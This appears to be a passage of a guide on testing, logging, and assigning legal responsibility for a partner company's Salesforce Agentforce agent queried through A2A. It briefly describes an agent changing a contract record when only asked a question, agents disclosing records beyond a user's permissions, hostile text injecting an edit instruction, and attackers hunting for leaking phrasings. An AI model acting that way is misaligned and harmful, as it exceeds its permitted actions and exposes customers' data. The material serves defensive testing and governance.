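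Ambiguity is less of a reason to delegate than it may seem. One Apex action would cover all 12 readings of Dana's question with two inputs, one offering three meanings of "northern" and the other four meanings of "may not renew". Dana or her assistant, rather than the outside agent, would choose the reading, and the company's log would contain the choice.

Tools also need maintenance. A company with 50 recurring questions might need dozens of them, and the assistant's model could pick the wrong one from a long list of similar descriptions. The contract query would still leave out Elm Insurance, but it would do so every time, so someone could notice and correct the query, whereas a free-form agent's list can change between runs.

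If Dana asks about renewals every week, her company should build the tool. Free-form delegation makes more sense for questions nobody has asked before, provided the agent can only read data and someone checks the answer before acting on it. In the partner-org case, the distributor would have to build the tool and may not do so for one reseller.

### Testing the called agent from outside

Dana's company can test an agent without knowing how it works by asking it questions whose answers the company already knows. Engineers call this black-box testing.

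#### Test accounts and marker records

In its own org, the company could create two test users with known access rights, one managing 20 invented accounts in the north and the other managing 20 in the south. The testers know which accounts meet each definition of "may not renew". They ask the agent the same question as each user and compare the replies. If the southern user gets northern accounts, the agent is returning data outside that user's permissions.

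The test questions have to go through the assistant and use the same login method as Dana's. A test in Salesforce's own chat window may run as a different user, in which case it doesn't show what happens when Dana asks through the assistant. Salesforce recommends testing individual tools with Apex's `runAs` method, which simulates users with different access. Those tests check what a tool returns for each user but not which tool the model will choose, so the company needs both kinds of test.

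The testers then add marker records, which are invented records that the test user isn't allowed to open. Each contains a name, number or phrase found nowhere else in the org.

| Marker | Where the testers put it | What it means if it turns up in a reply |
|---|---|---|
| An account called Quillmarsh Ferries | Another manager's territory | The agent reads accounts the user can't open |
| A margin of 73.19% | A hidden field on an account the user manages | The agent reads fields the user can't see |
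| The phrase "copper heron" | A support case closed to the user | The agent reads case text the user can't open |

A text search finds these markers, and each one points to a different failure. A missing marker is weaker evidence that the agent didn't read the record, because the agent may have read it and then omitted or paraphrased it. Testers can catch some of these cases with numbers. Suppose the northern renewals that the test user is allowed to see total $2 million, and the testers give Quillmarsh Ferries, which the user is not allowed to see, a $9 million contract. If the agent reports a total of $11 million, it has counted Quillmarsh without naming it.

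The testers also need records that the user is allowed to open and that the agent should return, because an agent that refuses every question would pass a test made up only of forbidden records.

In the partner-org case, the markers have to be in the distributor's org, so the distributor has to plant them or let someone else do it. Without the distributor's cooperation, the testers can only ask questions and look for names that seem out of place. If they succeed, they will have obtained real customers' data. Markers in a live org can also distort sales forecasts unless someone excludes them from the reports. A test copy of the org avoids this, but its settings may differ from the live org's.

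#### What 300 clean probes show

Suppose the company sends 300 probes and no reply contains anything it shouldn't. Let p be the chance that the agent discloses something on any one request. If the probes are independent, the chance of 300 clean replies is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The rule of three, a quick approximation that divides 3 by the number of clean probes, gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were 1%, 300 clean replies in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the company can reasonably treat higher rates as unlikely.

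At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% disclosure rate would mean about 100 disclosures a month. The true number may be zero, and the test result is consistent with both. Doubling the number of probes would halve the upper bound, provided they still produced no disclosures.

| Clean probes | 95% upper bound | Disclosures it allows in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
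| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Sending 30,000 probes one after another, at ten seconds each, would take about 83 hours, and each probe could use up a paid agent session. One disclosure in 300 probes would raise the upper bound on the disclosure rate to about 1.6%, or roughly 160 disclosures a month.

The arithmetic assumes that the probes are independent, which is hard to arrange. Joe Inzerillo, a president at Salesforce, said in TechTarget's *Salesforce releases Agentforce dev tools, updates Agent Fabric* that the same input to an agent won't necessarily give the same output. Testers should therefore repeat their questions, but ten repeats of one question provide less information than ten different questions. If the 300 probes are 30 questions asked ten times each, and the ten replies to each question always agree, the company has only 30 independent results and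 an upper bound of about 9.5%.

Real agents probably fall in between. Statisticians approximate the effective number of probes as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of probes, m is the number of repeats per question and ρ is the correlation between the replies. With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that gives about 55 probes and an upper bound of about 5%. The company can't estimate ρ from a test with no disclosures, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count only the different questions.

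The probes also have to resemble the requests staff actually send. Suppose 5% of requests concern complaints, so 15 of the 300 probes do too. If all 15 replies are clean, the upper bound on the disclosure rate for complaints is still 18%, or about 90 disclosures in 500 such requests a month. Because customers also write freely in complaints, the company should test them far more than their share of traffic suggests.

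#### Deliberate attacks and changes by the vendor

The 1% bound applies to requests like those in the test, and an attacker won't send typical requests. If one phrasing in 1,000 makes the agent reveal another manager's accounts, a test with 300 random phrasings would miss all such phrasings about 74% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and could then reuse it, so the number of disclosures would depend on how many times the attacker sends it. People hired to attack the agent can find such phrasings, but the company can't use the number they find to estimate the disclosure rate in ordinary traffic.

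The bound also stops applying when the vendor changes the language model or someone edits the agent's instructions, actions or permissions, because the probes tested the earlier version. Dana's company knows when its administrators change a setting in its own org and can repeat the test, though Salesforce may still change the underlying platform. The company can check for changes at the distributor by comparing the Agent Card each day with a saved copy, but the distributor can replace its model without changing the card.

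Regular probes can detect a change in how much the agent discloses, but only slowly. Suppose a change raises the disclosure rate from almost nothing to 5%, and the company sends ten new probes a day. It has a 95% chance of catching the change within six days. By then staff will have sent about 2,000 requests, and the agent will have disclosed something in about 100 of them. If the company learns of a change in advance, it can send 60 probes before letting any staff requests through.

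### Records on each side

When someone questions an answer later, the evidence is in two sets of logs. This is what each side could hold after Dana's question, if the distributor's agent runs on Agentforce:

| | Dana's company | The distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Dana's question, the sentence her assistant sent, and the time | The message as it arrived |
| Identity | Dana, her assistant and the token it used | The login and the connected app behind an API call |
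| Interpretation | Nothing, unless the reply explains it | The model calls and actions |
| Records | Customers named in the reply | The types of record involved and, with tracking turned on, the changed fields |
| Result | The reply and the gateway's decisions | The reply, with any quality scores and feedback |

#### Agentforce's audit trail

The distributor's column in that table comes from several Salesforce products. Event Monitoring records the app, user, object, operation and time of each API call an outside agent makes. Salesforce recommends also turning on field history tracking for every object an agent can modify, since Event Monitoring doesn't record what changed. These logs may show that the agent queried accounts but not which 300 it opened. A company that needs the individual names should have the agent's actions log them.

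Administrators can find hosted MCP traffic by filtering the "API Total Usage" log for rows where `API_CLIENT_CATEGORY` is `SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP`. They can then look for errors, unfamiliar addresses or sudden increases in a user's activity.

A second set of records covers the language model. Salesforce's *Generative AI Audit & Feedback Data Model* has separate tables for requests to the model, its responses, quality checks and users' feedback. Each request record includes the model's name, a session identifier and the amount of text generated, according to Salesforce's *Gen Ai Gateway Request DMO*. These records could help the distributor check whether Dana's lists changed when the model did.

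The fullest record is the session trace, which includes every turn, message, model call and action. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export that returns one session per request, and only if the session started within the previous 72 hours. An administrator has to turn on data collection beforehand. Saving all the traces from 10,000 sessions a month would take about 330 requests a day. If a director questions Dana's list at the end of the quarter, this export can no longer provide the trace, although the underlying data may still be in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. Salesforce's *New skill* (2026) describes a way to assemble a single session from that data, including its transcript, actions and tool calls.

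#### Joining the two logs

The A2A task ID lets the two companies match their records. The distributor's agent creates the ID and returns it with the task, and both companies should log it. Agentforce finds a trace by its session ID, so the distributor also has to record which session belonged to which task. Someone who reads "task 7f3, 09:01, five customers returned" in the assistant's log can then find the query that produced that result.

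Without a common ID, someone has to match the logs by time. Ten thousand requests a month, spread over 22 working days of eight hours, come to about one a minute. If a task takes two minutes, it will usually overlap with others, and a shared login at the distributor makes them look alike.

The assistant doesn't always receive a task ID. The connection can fail before the reply arrives, and an agent that answers with a plain message doesn't create a task. The assistant should therefore also log the message ID, which it chooses before sending.

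Logs can expose sensitive data. Salesforce advises companies to remove sensitive values from logged inputs and to make logs tamper-evident, meaning that any later change is detectable. But if Dana's company removes too much, it can no longer prove exactly what it told the distributor. It could keep the full text for a short time in a store that few people can open, and keep a copy without the sensitive values for longer.

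#### What stays unprovable

If the distributor shares nothing, Dana's company can show only what it sent and what it received. It can't establish which accounts the agent read but left out of its reply, which user the agent ran as, whether the agent consulted a third company, or whether it kept a copy of the question. A marker in the reply would prove that the agent could read the record containing it, but a reply without a marker proves very little. The audit rights in the contract determine whether the distributor has to open its logs.

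Even complete logs may show one service calling another without showing that anyone authorised the delegation, according to an O'Reilly article. In its example, a compliance team asks why a customer received a particular message. Four agents and two protocols were involved, and there is no record of the chain. The article's author has an interest in the problem because he is developing the Agent Identity Protocol, which is meant to supply that record.

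A valid token shows that Dana's assistant had permission to ask, but not that Dana asked this question. Her company can partly fix this on its own by storing her question, the sentence the assistant sent and the token's identifier together.

### Agent inventories

A company can't approve, test or log agents it doesn't know about. MuleSoft Agent Fabric catalogues agents in its Agent Registry. According to MuleSoft, scanners supply some of the entries by searching other platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Copilot Studio. MuleSoft added a scanner for ServiceNow in October 2026.

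Companies used to have to import Agentforce agents by hand and repeat the import whenever an agent changed. MuleSoft now has a scheduled scanner that collects each agent's definition, description and capabilities without reading any customer records. It can scan only Salesforce orgs that the company has connected to its MuleSoft account. Dana's company can scan its own orgs, but the distributor is unlikely to connect its org to her company's account. Her company could add the distributor's agent by hand, though the entry would contain only what the distributor publishes.

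The most useful fact about an agent would be which data it can reach. Salesforce says the scanners collect an agent's capabilities, its language model and "the data it has permission to access where available". Techzine also reported the "where available" qualification. An empty entry could therefore mean either that the agent has no access to data or that the scanner couldn't read its permissions. Even a filled entry may differ from the agent's effective permissions, which can depend on who is asking and which action runs.

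Listing an agent in the catalogue doesn't necessarily put it under the gateway's control. Until October 2026, Agent Fabric wrongly displayed scanned agents as managed instances, with options to apply policies. MuleSoft corrected this and also removed the policy tab for agents and MCP servers behind certain other vendors' gateways, where the button to apply a policy only returned an error.

The company can compare the catalogue with the gateway's log to find agents it has missed. The scanners find agents that exist, but the log records which addresses the company's assistants contact. If an address in the log has no entry in the catalogue, someone has connected an assistant to an outside agent that the company has never reviewed.

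## Who is responsible when the called agent discloses or changes data

Logs can help Dana's company reconstruct what an agent did, but the law and the company's contracts determine who has to report the damage, repair it and pay for it. The agent can't be held to any of these duties because it isn't a legal person.

Suppose Dana asks which northern accounts may not renew, and the reply includes customers she isn't allowed to see. Or suppose the agent only needs to read the contracts, but it marks Cedar Labs' renewal as signed. The contract query skips signed renewals, so Cedar Labs drops off the next list and nobody calls the customer before its contract runs out.

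### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in much the same form, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If the agent shows Dana five company names and their contract dates, the GDPR may not apply. It does apply if the reply names people who work there, or if a customer is a self-employed person trading under their own name. Confidentiality clauses and contract law cover data that isn't personal.

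Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. When the agent runs in the Salesforce org of Dana's company, the company is the controller and Salesforce is its processor. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025), the data processing addendum in its customer contracts covers Agentforce.

In the partner-org case, the distributor is normally the controller of the customer records in its org, with Salesforce as its processor. Dana's company becomes a separate controller of any personal data it receives and uses for its own sales. But if the distributor only looks after those customers on behalf of Dana's company, the distributor may be a processor. Each firm's role depends on what it does with the data, whatever label the contract uses.

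The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave its first views on AI agents in January 2026. It holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. According to *ICO tech futures report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the ICO doesn't accept that an agent's independence removes this responsibility. The ICO also lists difficulty in working out who is controller and who is processor as a new risk.

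The ICO's early views have no legal force of their own. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO explicitly doesn't present its report as guidance. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. That code will carry more weight than the report.

### Dana's sentence as an instruction

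Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between a controller and its processor. Under that contract, the processor has to:

- handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise
- get the controller's written authorisation before it uses another processor (a sub-processor), and impose the same duties on that firm
- let the controller audit its work

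It must also warn the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law.

A question typed into a chat window can be a documented instruction. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, accepts instructions in any documented form as long as the parties can keep a record. Dana's six-word question therefore probably meets the formal requirement if the company logs it. However, at least 12 queries would be defensible responses to it, so the record doesn't establish which one she authorised.

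Salesforce holds that customers give most of their instructions when they set up the agent. Its FAQ states that customers decide how to use Agentforce and define the agent's topics, instructions and actions. On this view, Salesforce has followed its customer's instructions as long as the agent stays within that setup. A company that tells its agent to "help with account questions" has given a very broad instruction, and Dana's sentence narrows it only as far as the model understands her.

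Article 28 also treats a processor as a controller if it decides the purposes and means of the processing. The board's guidance lets processors make technical choices but reserves some decisions for the controller, including whose data to use and which kinds. An agent that picks the records makes those decisions. If the agent runs in Dana's company's own org, the decisions are the company's, because it built the agent. If the distributor is her company's processor and its agent reads complaints that nobody mentioned, a regulator could argue that the distributor has become a controller for that processing.

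The rule on sub-processors is also hard to apply to opaque agents. As a processor, the distributor couldn't let its agent pass personal data to a third company for processing unless Dana's company had authorised it in writing. A general authorisation is enough, but the distributor then has to tell Dana's company about any new sub-processor and give it a chance to object. A2A doesn't require an agent to report whom it consulted, so the distributor would have to build this rule into the agent.

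Even inside Salesforce, the chain of sub-processors depends on the model. When Salesforce sends customer data directly to OpenAI, OpenAI is a sub-processor. When it uses an Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon is the sub-processor and Anthropic doesn't receive the data. Salesforce tells customers to ask their account executive which outside model their agent uses. If a customer connects a model under its own contract, Salesforce treats the provider as an outside application and leaves the customer to deal with the provider.

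### What Salesforce's terms assign to each side

In its standard customer contract, the *Main Services Agreement* (last updated on 1 June 2026), Salesforce agrees to maintain safeguards for customer data. These include measures against unauthorised access or disclosure, except disclosure by the customer or its users. Salesforce also promises that its AI features will process the data only according to the customer's "documented instructions", the phrase used in Article 28.

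The customer is responsible for its users, for the accuracy and legality of its data, and for how outside software works with the service. The agreement defines a user as an individual, which includes Dana but not her assistant. The assistant is a "Non-SFDC Application", a term that covers outside software provided by the customer or a third party. Salesforce accepts no responsibility for any disclosure, modification or deletion of customer data resulting from such software's access. It also treats any exchange of data with an outside provider as a matter between the customer and that provider.

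The privacy FAQ goes further, stating that the customer assumes "all responsibility" for what an agent produces. Salesforce published it for information only, so it is better evidence of Salesforce's position than of the customer's legal duties.

Some other clauses matter to companies that connect agents:

- A customer may not make the service available to anyone except itself and its users, unless its order form or Salesforce's documentation allows it. Salesforce's architecture guide describes partners' agents calling Agentforce, which suggests that it permits this. The distributor should still confirm it before opening its agent to Dana's assistant.
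- Nobody may access the service to monitor its performance or functionality, or for any other benchmarking or competitive purpose. This clause probably doesn't target customers that check their own agents for leaks, since Salesforce itself recommends tests. But Dana's company should get written permission before sending hundreds of probes to the distributor's org.
- Separate terms cover beta features, so a company that uses MuleSoft's A2A connector while it is in beta has to check what protection those terms provide.

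The text that Dana's assistant sends probably becomes the distributor's customer data once it reaches the distributor's org. Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026) warns that Agentforce may collect and store information from outside applications. If the assistant mentions Maria Lopez's illness, Salesforce will take instructions about that sentence from the distributor.

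### When Dana receives other managers' customers

In the company's own org, the most likely cause of a disclosure is a fixed account that can open every customer's record. The company is responsible because its administrators chose that account, and Dana did nothing wrong by asking. If an outside vendor built the assistant and set `bypassUser` to true against the company's wishes, the company may have a claim against the vendor. A claim against Salesforce would be more plausible if its platform ignored permissions that the company had set correctly, or if a platform flaw let the data out, as ForcedLeak could. Processors have their own security duties under the GDPR, and regulators can fine them directly.

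The incident may also be a personal data breach, even though no data left the company. A controller has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That exception may well apply when a sales manager sees the names of another region's contacts, but the company still has to document what happened. Salesforce's session trace export covers only sessions that started in the previous 72 hours, so a company that discovers the breach five days after the session started can no longer export the trace, even though it still has time to notify the regulator.

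If the distributor's agent returns records of customers that the two firms never agreed to share, the distributor has disclosed the data and has to assess the breach and perhaps report it. Dana's company can't simply keep the extra records, because it would need a lawful reason to use those people's data. It should tell the distributor and delete the records. Since its agreement with Salesforce doesn't cover the distributor's org, it would normally have to direct any claim to the distributor.

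### When the agent changes a contract record

The agent could mark Cedar Labs' renewal as signed only because it had an action that edits contracts and the running user had permission to edit them. If the agent was in the company's own Salesforce org, the company granted both. If the agent ran as Dana, the record may name her as the person who changed it.

The company could argue that Salesforce failed to follow its instructions, because Dana asked a question and the agent changed a record. Salesforce could reply that the company had configured the agent to edit contracts. The company would have a stronger case if its written instructions to the agent prohibited changes in response to a question, even if the model did not follow them. If personal data is involved, this argument affects compensation, because the GDPR makes a processor liable when it acts outside the controller's lawful instructions.

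Salesforce could also rely on its disclaimer for changes resulting from outside software's access, since the agent acted on the assistant's request. But the assistant sent only a question, and Salesforce's own product made the change, so the disclaimer may not apply. A company can avoid relying on either argument by giving the agent a running user that can't edit contracts.

In the partner-org case, the altered record belongs to the distributor. If the message from Dana's company only asked which customers might not renew, the distributor is probably responsible, because it let its partner's requests reach an action that could edit contracts. Dana's company can show what the message asked if it logged it. This changes if hostile text led Dana's assistant to add "and mark Cedar Labs as renewed", because her company then sent the instruction to change the record.

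Either firm could lose money when Cedar Labs leaves. How much it can recover depends on the contract between the two firms, including any limit on liability. Many commercial contracts exclude lost profits.

### Whether Salesforce masks personal data

Salesforce's documents conflict on whether data masking, which hides personal data from the language model, applies to agents. The 2025 FAQ describes masking as disabled for Agentforce. The architecture guide, which was on Salesforce's site in July 2026, describes the Trust Layer as masking confidential and personal information before it reaches the model. The Salesforce blog post *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* also lists masking among the safeguards for agents.

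The evidence strongly suggests that masking is off for agents. In the same month, Salesforce's training unit *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* still described it as disabled for them. *Agentforce Data Governance*, a page by the software vendor Atlan, reports the same, citing Salesforce's 2026 help pages. It adds that masking is off even when an agent uses a prompt template, a reusable set of instructions for the model. The architecture guide makes its claim in one sentence about document search, and that sentence is accurate for other Salesforce features where masking is still available, such as drafting replies to customers.

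Dana's company should therefore assume that the model behind an Agentforce agent receives real names and details. Salesforce says its agreements with outside model providers prohibit them from keeping the data or training on it.

Trust Layer masking wouldn't have prevented either incident. It hides data from the model's provider, but according to Salesforce's training unit, the Trust Layer puts the real values back into the model's response, so Dana would still have read about other managers' customers. Permissions control what Dana can see. Data 360 has a separate kind of masking that hides fields depending on who is querying them. It could keep a hidden profit margin from the agent, but only for data in Data 360 or connected to it.

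ServiceNow says its privacy layer masks sensitive data in AI agents' prompts before the data leaves the customer's instance, using patterns the customer can define.

### Official guidance

The GDPR's duties are binding, but most of what governments have published specifically about AI agents is advice.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, make specific people accountable for it, use technical controls, and give users clear information. For agents that involve outside suppliers, it suggests that contracts set out each party's obligations.

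In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the standards agency NIST, issued a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The NCCoE asked industry how existing standards such as OAuth could identify agents, limit their authority and link their actions to a person. The paper only proposes a project, so it doesn't impose any duties on Dana's company.

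The national cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have also issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and plan for agents to behave unexpectedly. A read-only account for Dana's renewal question would fit this advice.

Advice can still matter in a legal dispute. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, so a regulator could ask why a company ignored well-known recommendations. For example, a company would struggle to justify giving a question-answering agent permission to edit every contract.

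### Contract terms for an agent the caller can't inspect

The A2A protocol doesn't require the distributor to explain how its agent works, so Dana's company has to ask for that information in the contract.

| Term | What the distributor would agree to | Why it might refuse | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running user's rights | Describe which records and fields the agent can read or edit when Dana's company asks | A list of permissions could help an attacker and reveal how it organises other customers' data | Describe only this partner's access, and guarantee that it is read-only |
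| Notice of changes | Give warning before it changes the agent's model, instructions, actions or permissions | It changes the agent often, and its vendor may change the platform without asking | Advance notice of changes to permissions and definitions, and a dated list of the rest |
| Shared logs | Keep the task ID, running user, actions and queries, and provide them on request | The logs may contain trade secrets and other customers' data | An extract for one disputed task |
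| Audit | Let Dana's company inspect the agent's settings and logs | Inspections are expensive and expose confidential information | An independent auditor, or inspections only after an incident |
| Withdrawal of access | Stop the connection at once on request, and delete the questions it has stored | It may have to keep some records by law | Immediate cut-off, with a fixed date for deleting everything else |

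The distributor's legal role affects how much it can refuse. If it is a processor for Dana's company, Article 28 entitles her company to audits and requires the distributor to delete or return personal data when the work ends. The firms can negotiate how an audit works, but they can't remove the right to one. If the distributor is a separate controller, Dana's company generally has only the rights it can negotiate.

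Protecting internal logic, one of the design aims in Salesforce's architecture guide, is a fair reason to withhold the agent's instructions but a weak reason to withhold a description of the access a partner already has. The distributor can keep its scoring formula private and still explain that its agent may read names and contract dates for 200 shared customers.

The distributor may also struggle to give notice of changes because it depends on Salesforce. Under Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy*, a new version takes effect as soon as Salesforce posts it, and breaking the policy is a material breach of the customer's main agreement. The distributor can't promise Dana's company 30 days' warning of a rule that it may learn about on the day it applies, but it can promise to pass the news on promptly. For changes the distributor makes itself, the architecture guide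 supports a stricter clause, since Salesforce advises requiring approval for Agent Card updates that affect callers.

Independent reports are a useful but limited substitute for an audit. Agentforce has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines a service's security controls over a period of time. The report covers Salesforce's platform, but not which account the distributor chose for its agent or whether one of the agent's actions ignores permissions. Those settings are the most likely to show Dana the wrong customers' data.

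Logs also need to be kept long enough for someone to notice a problem. Atlan notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A question about renewals probably isn't high-risk under that law, but six months is still a sensible period to ask for. Cedar Labs' contract had 50 days left when the agent changed its record, so Dana's company might not discover the mistake until the customer had gone. With a log from that day, the company could at least show which agent made the change.
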